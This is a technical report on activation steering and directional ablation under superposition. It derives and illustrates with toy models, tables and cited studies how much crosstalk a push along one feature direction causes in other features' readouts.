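# How much should changing one feature direction disturb the others? Predicted crosstalk under superposition

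## Features, overlapping directions and the two interventions

Activation steering changes a neural network's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. A network such as a language model passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called the activation, which we can treat as a vector in a space with one dimension per number. Certain directions in that space are associated with recognisable properties of the text, such as its sentiment. Adding a vector along such a direction tends to strengthen that property in the model's output, while removing the activation's component along the direction tends to weaken it.

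Both operations can also affect other features. Networks seem to represent more properties than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. If so, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles, and moving an activation along one also moves it partly along others. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Spectral Superposition* that modifying one feature "inevitably perturbs others". In simple models, one can calculate by how much.

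### Activations as sums of directions

Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value that is zero when the property is absent. This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three candidates: any function of the input, any property a human can interpret, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. It uses the third but warns against becoming attached to it.

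Their account of how features sit inside an activation is more definite. Each feature i has a feature direction wᵢ, here always a vector of length one, and the activation h is the sum of all N directions, each weighted by the current value xᵢ of its feature:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N

If a passage is in French and mentions a dog, two of the weights are above zero and the activation contains some of each direction. These properties may depend on the text in complicated ways, and only the last step, from feature values to activation, is linear. This description is an approximation for real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes some language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle, which a single direction per feature captures badly.

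The overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between their directions, cᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ. It is 0 at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are N > m features, some must overlap. The N-by-N matrix of overlaps has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to N, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared entries. It is smallest when those m eigenvalues are equal, which gives N²/m. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of N leaves a total squared overlap of at least N(N − m)/m off the diagonal.

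At least one pair therefore has an overlap of √((N − m)/(m(N − 1))) or more, ignoring sign. For 400 features in 30 dimensions, that is 0.18. In 4,096 dimensions, this lower bound stays below 1/64 however many features there are. The number of directions that are perpendicular to within a fixed tolerance can grow exponentially with m. The bound does not determine which pairs overlap. A network might spread small overlaps across all pairs, or keep most pairs perpendicular and let a few overlap heavily.

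### The toy model

Whether a trained network would ever choose such an arrangement was an open question until Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect. It squeezes a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Its length is near one if the network represents the feature and near zero if it doesn't. The bias b shifts each output, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the synthetic training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error of the recovered values, weighted by each feature's importance.

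With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represents depends on S. When features are always active, it represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At S = 0.8 it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At S = 0.9 it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The same network without the ReLU never does this. Representing another feature reduces one term in its loss, but a second term penalizes the squared overlap of every pair of features. Once the dimensions run out, the penalty always cancels the gain. Sparsity and the ReLU change that balance. Sparse features are rarely active together, so inputs with a single active feature come to dominate the loss. On those inputs, the only damage is a false reading on absent features, which the ReLU can erase. It sets negative false readings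 to zero without shrinking the true reading. It also sets small positive ones to zero if the bias is negative enough, but that bias shrinks the true reading too.

If one feature in the pentagon is active at value 1, the activation is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along each of the two far ones. The ReLU removes the two negative errors, so only the two errors of 0.31 need a bias.

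Sparsity would not have been enough without a nonlinear readout, as a still smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows. It stores two on-or-off features in one dimension by pointing them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and each feature is on with probability p. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both are on, and accounts for a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 95 per cent at p = 0.05. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are.

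How far any of this carries over to large networks is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize".

### Readouts

Later computation in a network can use a feature only by extracting its value from h, and whatever does so is a readout. The simplest is a dot product with some vector vᵢ. It splits into parts:

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + vᵢ·ξ

The leading term is the signal, the sum is the contribution from the other active features, and ξ is anything in the activation that the features do not account for. Shi and colleagues call the sum cross-talk. This report calls it background interference, because it exists without any intervention on the network and the report uses "crosstalk" for something else.

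A readout is tied if it uses the feature's own direction, vᵢ = wᵢ, as the toy model does before its bias and ReLU, and untied if it uses another direction. When the feature directions are spread evenly enough to minimize total overlap, and the feature values are uncorrelated with equal variance, the tied readout's squared error is N/m times that of the best untied linear readout. A trained network need not use tied readouts, so an experimenter who measures along wᵢ may be measuring something that the next layer never computes.

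### Amplification and directional ablation

Amplification, the usual form of steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αwᵢ

Since wᵢ has length one, α is the length of the added vector. Activations differ in length between models and layers, so a more useful measure is the relative norm, which is α divided by the length of h. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) scaled each push to 1, 2.5 or 5 per cent of the activation's length at that token (a word or piece of a word). In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave strengths relative to the average activation length at a layer. In one experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, they used a strength of 0.5 (50 per cent) at several middle layers. Per layer, the strongest of these pushes has fifty times the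 relative norm of the weakest.

Directional ablation removes whatever the activation contains along a direction:

h′ = h − (wᵢ·h)wᵢ

After the direction is removed, the tied readout of feature i is exactly zero. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) points out that reversing the sign of wᵢ changes nothing, so the experimenter doesn't need to choose a sign. They don't need to choose a strength either, unless they remove only a fraction. The study's protocol removes the direction at every layer and every token so that later layers cannot reintroduce it.

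Ablation is amplification with α = −(wᵢ·h). Both operations move the activation along the same line, so one calculation of the disturbance can serve for both. In ablation, however, the length of the change depends on the input and includes background interference. In the pentagon, ablating a neighbour of the active feature removes a component of length 0.31, although the ablated feature was absent. Ablating one direction, or set of directions, may therefore disturb an activation more than ablating another. For this reason, Khan and colleagues ran a second comparison of emotion directions with random ones in which they matched the size of the change.

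### Where the directions come from

In the toy model one reads the directions off W. In a language model nobody knows them, and experimenters use estimates.

The most common way to estimate a feature's direction is a difference of means. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the method, which averages a model's activations on text that expresses a concept and subtracts the average on text that does not. Sofroniew and colleagues used a variant for 171 emotion words. They had the model write stories in which a character feels each emotion, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. The resulting vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. The team removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text, but thought some confounds probably remained. A direction estimated by averaging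 can contain parts of several features, in which case steering with it changes all of them at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no labelled concept and rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an encoder that computes a coefficient for each direction and a decoder that sums the directions weighted by those coefficients. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active coefficients. The learned units are best called latents rather than features, because one feature may be split across several latents or absorbed into a more specific one, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) explains. The experimenter also chooses the number of latents. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude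 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active, but neither figure is a count of the model's features, and N is unknown for real models.

### Two kinds of density, and the notation

"Dense" can describe features that are often active or features that are tightly packed, and the two affect interference differently. Activation probability, p, is how often a feature is nonzero. In the toy model it equals 1 − S, and Elhage and colleagues call it activation density. The packing ratio, N/m, is the number of features per dimension, and it determines how much feature directions must overlap. On a given input, an average of k = pN features are active and can interfere. A pentagon (five features in two dimensions) trained at p = 0.05 has rarely active features but a packing ratio of 2.5. The two quantities are linked in training because the network can pack more features when they are rarer.

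Activation probability does not determine how large the active values are. In the original toy model, they range from 0 to 1. The version in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) zeroes every value below the threshold S, so at S = 0.95 the remaining nonzero values all lie between 0.95 and 1. The size of an active feature therefore needs its own symbol.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
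| N, m | number of features; number of dimensions |
| N/m | packing ratio |
| p | activation probability |
| k | number of features active at once |
| xᵢ, wᵢ | value and unit direction of feature i |
| cᵢⱼ | overlap between features i and j |
| a | typical value of an active feature |
| α | length of the vector that an intervention adds |
| α/‖h‖ | relative norm, with ‖h‖ the length of the activation |

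If overlaps are small and k features are active at about size a, the activation has a length of roughly a√k. We can use this to convert a relative norm into multiples of a feature's usual value. With 100 active features, a relative norm of 5 per cent adds half of one feature's usual value, and a relative norm of 50 per cent adds five times the usual value.

### Crosstalk and other off-target effects

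Crosstalk is the change that an intervention causes in other features' readouts through overlap. An off-target effect is any observed change that the intervention did not aim at, whatever its cause. Crosstalk can produce off-target effects, but they can also have other causes. A steering vector estimated from averages may itself contain a second feature, or later layers may respond to the target feature as they should. For example, steering a model towards concision can make it seem less expert, a case that *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work. This can happen even if the two directions are perpendicular, because a short answer has less room to display knowledge.

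When Ong and colleagues steered three language models and scored 67 behaviours, similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. The directions were estimates and the scores came from finished text, many steps after the intervention, so this figure does not measure crosstalk. It is still a reason not to attribute every side effect to overlap between directions.

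Crosstalk is not always a fault. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions because they seldom occur together, from structural interference, where the sharing reflects a real relation, as between neighbouring days of the week. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between correlated features can help a network reconstruct them. If the directions for anger and hostility overlap for that reason, a change in hostility caused by changing anger is still crosstalk by the definition above, though few people would call it an error.

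With a tied linear readout, adding a length α along direction wᵢ moves the readout of every other feature j by αcᵢⱼ, the added length times the overlap. The hard part is knowing how large the overlaps are, how they add up over thousands of features, and how much of the movement remains when the readout is nonlinear.

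## The linear prediction: overlap multiplied by the size of the push

Adding a vector of length α along the direction of feature i moves the readout of feature j by

Δⱼ = α(vⱼ·wᵢ)

For a tied readout, this is αcᵢⱼ. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to steering with sparse autoencoder directions. The shift is the same on every input because a linear readout of h + αwᵢ is the readout of the activation h plus the readout of αwᵢ.

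The target's tied readout moves by α, the size of the push, so the overlap is the ratio of the side effect to the intended effect. If anger and hostility overlap by 0.3, a push that raises the reading for anger by 2 raises the reading for hostility by 0.6, and a push twice as strong doubles both. As long as readouts stay linear, a weaker push reduces both effects by the same proportion, so it doesn't make steering more precise.

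### Ablation removes only what is present

An amplification can be as long as the experimenter likes, but ablation has a ceiling. It subtracts the activation's component along wᵢ, so a tied readout of feature j moves by

Δⱼ = −cᵢⱼ(wᵢ·h)

That component cannot be longer than the activation, so the shift never exceeds the overlap times ‖h‖. The component is usually far smaller than ‖h‖. It is the sum of the feature's own value, the background interference on its readout, and any contribution from parts of the activation that the features do not account for.

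Suppose feature i is active at a typical value a and the background is small by comparison. Ablating feature i then changes readout j by about −cᵢⱼa, which removes the interference of +cᵢⱼa that feature i had been adding to that readout. Ablating an active feature therefore tends to make the other linear readouts more accurate, even though an experimenter who compares them before and after will measure a change in each.

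If feature i is absent, ablation removes only background, and readout j shifts by an overlap multiplied by a sum of other overlaps. In the simplest case, feature j is the only active feature. The component along wᵢ is then cᵢⱼxⱼ, and ablating it lowers readout j by cᵢⱼ²xⱼ. An overlap of 0.1 reduces the readout by 1 per cent, and an overlap of 0.5 reduces it by 25 per cent. Here the loss is real damage, since the ablated component came from feature j.

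### When crosstalk is symmetric

The shifts for all pairs form a matrix, with one column for each feature pushed and one row for each readout. With tied readouts and a push of fixed length, this matrix is α times WᵀW. It is symmetric because cᵢⱼ = cⱼᵢ, so a push along anger moves the hostility readout exactly as far as the same push along hostility moves the anger readout.

Untied readouts replace WᵀW with VᵀW, so vⱼ·wᵢ need not equal vᵢ·wⱼ. For example, two unit feature directions 60° apart overlap by 0.5. Suppose readout 2 is tied, while readout 1 uses a vector in the same plane, perpendicular to w₂ and scaled so that it still gives the full value of feature 1. A push of size α along w₁ then moves readout 2 by 0.5α, but a push along w₂ does not move readout 1.

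In the same arrangement, ablating a feature direction can introduce an error into the readout it was meant to silence. If only feature 2 is active, at value 1, readout 1 is correctly zero, but the activation still has a component of 0.5 along w₁. Ablating w₁ removes that component, and readout 1 falls to −0.5.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) describes a similar asymmetry inside SAEs, where the encoder and decoder can use different directions. The overlap between two decoder directions is symmetric, but one latent's contribution to another's encoder score is not, because it depends on the first latent's decoder direction and on the direction and length of the second latent's encoder vector. Some steering experiments find asymmetric side effects, which counts against tied linear readouts but not against crosstalk in general.

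### Five features in two dimensions

The overlaps in the toy model's pentagon are large enough to show these effects. With the features numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.309, and directions two places apart by −0.809. In this example, only feature 1 is active, at value 1. The table shows the five tied readouts, before any bias or ReLU, with no intervention and after each of four interventions.

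| Readout | No intervention | Amplify 2 by 1 | Ablate 1 | Ablate 2 | Ablate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (active) | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −1.62 | 0 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.35 |

Ablating feature 1 sets every readout to zero, since nothing else was active. Ablating feature 2, which was absent, lowers feature 1's reading by a tenth and nearly doubles the false reading for feature 5. Ablating feature 3, also absent, lowers feature 1's reading by two thirds, because the two features' directions are almost opposite and ablation removes the component along a direction whether it is positive or negative.

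A push of length α along any one of the five directions moves two of the other readouts by 0.309α and the other two by −0.809α. Positive and negative shifts would partly cancel in a plain sum, so the sum of squares is a better measure of the total disturbance. It is (2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545)α², or 1.5α², compared with α² for the target itself. Elhage and colleagues compute the same sum of squared overlaps for each feature in their toy models. They point out that when this sum is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate a direction as strongly as its own feature can.

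Other regular shapes that appear in toy models have smaller totals. Two opposite directions on a line give 1, three directions at 120° in a plane give 0.5, and the four corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions give 1/3. These totals, and the pentagon's, all equal N/m − 1 for N directions in m dimensions.

### From one pair to all of them

To see why, take any vector δ that an experimenter might add. The squared movements of all N tied readouts sum to

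Σⱼ(wⱼ·δ)² = δᵀ(WWᵀ)δ

The m-by-m matrix WWᵀ describes how the feature directions spread over the space. It shares its nonzero eigenvalues with the overlap matrix WᵀW, so the total squared overlap is smallest when all m of them equal N/m. Directions with this property form what mathematicians call a tight frame. For a tight frame WWᵀ is N/m times the identity matrix, and a push of length α produces a total squared movement of α²N/m, whatever its direction. If the push runs along a feature direction, α² of that total belongs to the target, which leaves

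off-target total = α²(N/m − 1)

In any other arrangement some features may do better, but the average over all features is higher.

Spread over the other N − 1 readouts, this total gives a typical overlap of √((N − m)/(m(N − 1))). This equals the Welch bound, the lower bound on a network's largest overlap from the previous section. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to 1/√m. Directions reach it only if every pair overlaps by the same amount, ignoring sign. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that such a set can contain at most m(m + 1)/2 directions, or 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. Tight frames don't need equal overlaps. For example, the pentagon is a tight frame with overlaps of two sizes.

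The formula also covers pushes that don't correspond to any feature. Experimenters often use a random vector of the same length as a control, and in a tight frame it produces the same total movement, α²N/m. When N/m is large, a random push disturbs the other features about as much as a feature push does.

Replacing the tied readout with another linear readout would not help either. For a tight frame, the untied readout with the smallest reconstruction error is the tied readout multiplied by m/N, which reduces the crosstalk and the response to the target by the same factor. Among linear readouts that respond at full strength to their own feature, the tied one has the least total crosstalk from pushes along the other features.

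Real feature directions may be far from evenly spread. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) define collateral damage as the average squared change along non-target feature directions, the same kind of quadratic form as above. They argue that if features form clusters, steering towards a cluster disturbs many of them at once. A hundred features that each overlap the target by 0.5 add 25α² to the total, slightly more than 100,000 evenly spread features produce in 4,096 dimensions.

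Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues substitute a matrix they can measure, the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. The total now weights each feature by how often and how strongly the text activates it, so a rare feature contributes little even if the push changes its readout a lot.

### More features, more dimensions

In a model with 4,096 dimensions and, as a guess, 100,000 features whose directions are evenly spread, the off-target total is 23.4α² and the typical overlap is 0.0153.

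Random directions do almost as well. The overlap of two random unit vectors is zero on average, and its square averages 1/m, because the squares of a unit vector's m components add up to one and each has the same average. The typical overlap is therefore 1/√m, or 0.0156, and the total is 24.4α², only one α² above the minimum.

The sizes of random overlaps vary, roughly following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√m. Half of the 100,000 readouts move by less than about 0.011α, about 270 move by more than 0.047α, and about six by more than 0.0625α. A given direction's largest overlap with any other is roughly √(2 ln N/m), or 0.075. The largest overlap among all five billion pairs is about 0.10.

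The next table shows how these figures change with the number of features and dimensions. The formula for the largest overlap gives values that are slightly too high at these sizes, by about 0.005 in the second row.

| Features N | Dimensions m | Typical overlap, random directions | Largest overlap with one given direction | Minimum off-target total (in α²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 1.4 |
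| 100,000 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.075 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 243 |
| 100,000 | 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.150 | 97 |
| 100,000 | 16,384 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 5 |

Adding features does not change the typical overlap between two random directions, since the angle between them does not depend on how many others there are. The total squared overlap grows almost in proportion to N, because each new feature adds another 1/m. The largest overlap also grows, because more draws make extreme values more likely. But the tail of the bell curve is so thin that a hundred times as many features raise the largest overlap by only about a fifth. Evenly spread directions differ from random ones mainly when N is close to m. Their overlaps are zero when N = m and reach 95 per cent of 1/√m by N = 10m.

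With the number of features fixed, quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the typical and largest overlaps and cuts the packing ratio to a quarter. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, the total crosstalk stays the same but is spread over more, smaller shifts.

Since N is unknown for language models, the total is the least certain of these predictions. The typical overlap barely depends on N, so its prediction is more certain.

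### Overlaps in language models

Researchers can read one large set of directions straight from a language model's weights. The output head is a matrix with a row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its row with the final activation. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features and the rows, scaled to length one, as their directions in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap roughly followed 1/m, as the geometry predicts. The data were too noisy for them to fit a line, and output tokens may not resemble features in the middle of a model. Even so, the result suggests that 1/√m is a reasonable guess for the size of the overlap between an average pair across a wide range of widths.

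A mean squared overlap of 1/m may be a poor guess for rare features. In the same paper's toy models, where features differ in frequency, the frequent ones spread out and their mean squared overlap matches the Welch bound. The rare ones crowd together, with a mean squared overlap that is always above 1/m and is close to 1 in some of the trained networks. Pushing one rare feature in such a network would move some of the other rare ones almost as far as the target.

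Researchers have to estimate the directions of features inside a language model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares two SAE dictionaries in 3,584 dimensions, one for a Gemma model and the other for the changes that fine-tuning made to it. The cosine between each of the 16,384 latents in the fine-tuning dictionary and its closest direction in the other dictionary averages about 0.071. The largest of 16,384 random cosines in that space would also be about 0.07, so the two dictionaries are about as closely related as random directions, except for a handful of latents. The paper interprets the average as weak but real alignment because random vectors have an expected cosine of about zero, but that expectation applies to a single random pair, not to the closest of 16,384.

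Overlaps within a single dictionary can be much larger. Khan, Channawar and colleagues selected latents that respond to unsafe requests and affect the output of Google's Gemma-2 models. The average overlap between a selected latent and the nearest other latent was 0.37 to 0.40 in dictionaries of 16,384 latents, and 0.55 in a dictionary of 65,536. Random directions would give less than 0.10 in every case. In the larger dictionary, the fifty nearest latents overlapped the selected latent by 0.32 on average, compared with about 0.07 for random directions.

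Part of this excess comes from the SAE rather than the model. At the same layer of the same model, the larger dictionary raised the nearest overlap from 0.39 to 0.55, although the model's own features had not changed. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several nearly parallel latents. The SAE's design also affects overlap. Costa and Tolooshams show that an SAE with tied, unit-length weights and no bias tends to put latents that are active together at right angles, whereas biases and separate encoder directions allow more overlap. Crosstalk predictions can therefore differ between two SAEs for the same layer. Such artefacts probably do not explain all of a gap this large, and there are good reasons for related features to lie close together.

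### Background interference

Even without an intervention, readouts are not clean. Suppose that feature j is absent, that k other features are active at about size a, and that their overlaps with j behave like random draws. Readout j is then a sum of k terms with mixed signs, each of typical size a/√m. In such a sum the squares add, so its typical size is

background ≈ a√(k/m)

With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, an absent feature reads about 0.16 of its usual active value, in either direction.

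Shi and colleagues limit the worst case to kμ for values no larger than 1, where μ is the largest overlap in the network. For 100,000 random directions, this limit is 100 × 0.10 = 10, more than sixty times the typical figure. It is reached only if every active feature overlaps feature j by the maximum amount and with the same sign.

The crosstalk from a push has a typical size of α/√m. The activation has a length of about a√k, so dividing the crosstalk by the background gives

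crosstalk / background ≈ α/(a√k) ≈ α/‖h‖

In a typical readout, the ratio of crosstalk to background is the relative norm, which is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation. Crosstalk therefore matches the background when the added vector is as long as the activation. The numbers of features and dimensions cancel because crosstalk and background are both projections of a vector onto an unrelated direction, and in m dimensions such a projection is typically 1/√m of the vector's length.

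Most pushes are therefore hard to notice in a typical readout. If crosstalk and background are independent, a push with a relative norm of 5 per cent widens the spread of readings by about 0.1 per cent, one of 50 per cent widens it by 12 per cent, and one of 100 per cent widens it by 41 per cent. Ablation is a modest push on this scale. Its relative norm is about 1/√k for one of k active features (10 per cent when k = 100) and about 1/√m for an absent feature in m dimensions (1.6 per cent when m = 4,096).

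A push too small to distinguish from the background in almost all features can still be obvious in the few that lie close to the target. The shift in a readout with overlap c is as large as the background when the push has a relative norm of 1/(c√m). This norm is about 20 per cent for the nearest of 100,000 random directions, but only 4 per cent for an overlap of 0.4, like those between the Gemma latents.

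Crosstalk from the push also stays at αcᵢⱼ for every text, whereas background interference varies from text to text and tends to average out over many of them.

Training limits background interference in a way that does not protect against interventions. Costa and Tolooshams measure the interference between two latents as the product of their overlap, how often both are active, and the average product of their values when they are. By this measure, two features that never occur together can overlap heavily without interfering. But an experimenter who pushes one of them on a text that contains the other makes both active at once. Ivanov and colleagues suggest marine biology and abstract algebra as an example of features that might overlap in this way. Steering a text about algebra towards marine biology would then produce crosstalk that rarely occurred in training. Background interference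 on ordinary text may therefore understate how much feature directions overlap.

### Correlated features

Random overlap is a sensible assumption for unrelated features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* examines what happens when features are correlated. It trains the ReLU toy network on inputs that each record which of 10,000 common words occur in a block of Wikipedia text. The features are the words, so they are known exactly, and their correlations come from real text.

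In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months form a circle in calendar order, since neighbouring months often appear in the same block. The direction for "Christmas" lies towards December. This overlap is useful because when "December" is present, it raises the reading for "Christmas", which has a good chance of being present too. When all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, so they do not produce a false reading for the word.

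The word "Beatles" depends even more on its context. When it is the only word in the input, the network recovers almost none of it. On real text, the network accounts for more than half of the word's variance, and in 81 per cent of the held-out samples that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reconstruction. Most of what the network recovers about the word reaches its readout through overlap with other words. If related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading.

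Overlapping related features also requires smaller weights. The squared weights add up to about N in a network that gives every feature a full-length direction and filters out the interference, but to m in one that stores only the m main patterns in which features occur together. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the second solution, as does a narrow layer. In the word experiments, clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but adding weight decay made them reappear.

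At 800 dimensions, linear readouts met the study's threshold for recovery only for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. If language models are similar, the formula αcᵢⱼ would describe how a network reads its most common features but would be only a starting point for many others.

Correlation can also change which features overlap without changing the total. Twelve directions spaced evenly around a circle form a tight frame in two dimensions, so the off-target total is (12/2 − 1)α², or 5α², whatever the order of the features. If they are in calendar order, pushing January moves December and February by 0.87α each and July by −α. A different order would assign the same shifts to different months. In a synthetic experiment with twelve cyclically correlated features, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite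 pairs when it had six to ten, and all at right angles when it had twelve. Even if the correlation between two features stays the same, they can therefore have strong crosstalk in one network and none in a wider one.

Crosstalk between related features may contribute to the effect an experimenter wants. Khan, Channawar and colleagues measured how hard they had to push each latent to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma-2, latents with closer neighbours generally needed smaller pushes, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55. The researchers suggest that the push also activates neighbouring latents that promote refusal. The neighbours of the easily steered latents were 3.4 times as well aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of the others. This evidence is correlational and concerns a single behaviour. The pattern was weaker in Meta's Llama 3.1,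 and in Alibaba's Qwen3 closeness did not predict the size of the push among the latents that responded.

An overlap of 0.016 is a reasonable estimate for unrelated features in 4,096 dimensions. The overlap between related features, such as anger and hostility, could be twenty times as large, so an experimenter should measure it before predicting the crosstalk.

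## How nonlinear readouts suppress small crosstalk

A typical neuron takes a dot product with the activation, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. This gives the readout a threshold, and shifts that keep the result below it do not affect later computation. The linear formulas leave out this effect because they assume that later computation uses every reading unchanged.

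### Absent and active features

Consider the readout

yⱼ = ReLU(vⱼ·h − b)

with a threshold b above zero. (The toy model adds its bias, so a threshold there is a negative bias.) We can call vⱼ·h the reading and yⱼ the output. As before, a push of length α moves the reading by αc, with c the overlap between vⱼ and the pushed direction.

If feature j is absent, its reading consists of background interference and normally lies some distance g below the threshold b. The output stays at exactly zero until the shift αc exceeds g, and then equals αc − g. A negative shift moves the reading further below b, so the output remains zero.

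If feature j is active and its reading stays above b, the threshold does not suppress the crosstalk, and the output rises or falls by the full αc. A negative shift large enough to push the reading below b reduces the output to zero.

In the pentagon, the threshold suppresses some crosstalk but not all of it. With feature 1 active at value 1 and a threshold of 0.31, only feature 1 has a nonzero output, 0.69. Pushing feature 2 by 1 raises that output to 1.00 and turns feature 2 on, also at 1.00. The other three readings move by 0.31 or 0.81, but their outputs stay at zero. Ablating feature 2 instead lowers feature 1's output to 0.60 and lifts feature 5's reading above the threshold, so feature 5 turns on even though it is not in the input.

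For small pushes, then, only the k active features are exposed, rather than all N. With random directions and linear readouts, the squared shifts add up to about α²N/m. Thresholds multiply this total by k/N, the activation probability p, which leaves about α²k/m. For 100 active features out of 100,000 in 4,096 dimensions, the total falls from 24α² to 0.024α². For a fixed k, the total no longer depends on the packing ratio N/m.

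The target also has a threshold, so if it is absent, a push shorter than about b shifts every active feature but leaves the target's output at zero. A somewhat stronger push turns the target on while nearly all other absent features stay off. Steering is therefore most precise within a range of strengths, whereas with linear readouts the ratio of side effect to intended effect was the same at every strength.

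Many language models use smooth variants of the ReLU, such as the GELU, which let a little signal through near the threshold. We should expect these functions to suppress small crosstalk strongly but not completely.

### The price of a threshold

Subtracting b from every reading also reduces the real signals. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks partly compensate by making the feature directions slightly longer than one. In the pentagon, completely silencing both neighbours of an active feature while still reporting a value of 1 as 1 requires a squared length of 1.45 for each direction and a threshold of 0.45. A true value of 0.5 then comes out as 0.28, and any true value below 0.31 disappears. The trained networks instead use a small bias, which leaves some false readings.

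Rescaling has a second drawback, which matters more for interventions. A readout with a threshold of 0.7 turns a true value of 1 into 0.3, so later weights must multiply the output by 3.3 to restore it. The threshold hides crosstalk when a feature is absent, but when the feature is active, these weights also multiply any crosstalk on it by 3.3.

A function that outputs zero below a threshold and passes the reading unchanged above it avoids the shrinkage. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) suggests using such a function in SAEs. Real signals keep their full size, but so do false signals that exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a reading just above it produces an output of about 0.7, whereas a ReLU with the same threshold would output almost zero.

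How much the shrinkage matters depends on what later computation uses. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) distinguishes recovering the values of features from recovering only which features are present. When features outnumber dimensions, no linear readout can recover all the values exactly, but a threshold can correctly identify which features are present if few enough are active. Crosstalk below the threshold harms only the recovery of values.

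The best threshold is closer to the active value than to the absent value, because absent features vastly outnumber active ones and so produce more extreme readings. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a layer needs to compute the logical AND of every pair of features from random directions. When active features are very rare, moving the threshold from the midpoint to its best position cuts the required number of dimensions to a quarter.

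### A dose-response calculation

An idealised calculation can estimate how strong a push must be before it turns on features that are not in the input. It assumes 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, with 100 of them active at value 1, and overlaps that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/64. Each feature has its own tied readout with a threshold of 0.7, and the pushed feature is absent at the start. The activation has a length of about 10.

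The calculation is simple because of a result that Li and colleagues prove for random directions. Given the activation, the readings of absent features are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation is the length of the activation divided by √m. Their argument uses only the fact that the directions of absent features are independent of the activation. That remains true after a push along some other feature's direction, so the push matters only through the new length, √(k + α²). The expected number of absent features above the threshold is

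(N − k) · Q(b√m / √(k + α²))

where Q(t) is the share of a bell curve lying more than t standard deviations above its centre. Here b√m is 44.8. A similar formula gives the number of active features whose readings drop below the threshold.

| Push α | Relative norm | Length afterwards | Absent features above threshold | Active features below threshold (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 | 0.4 | 3 |
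| 2.5 | 25% | 10.3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 50% | 11.2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 100% | 14.1 | 77 | 9 |
| 20 | 200% | 22.4 | 2,250 | 20 |

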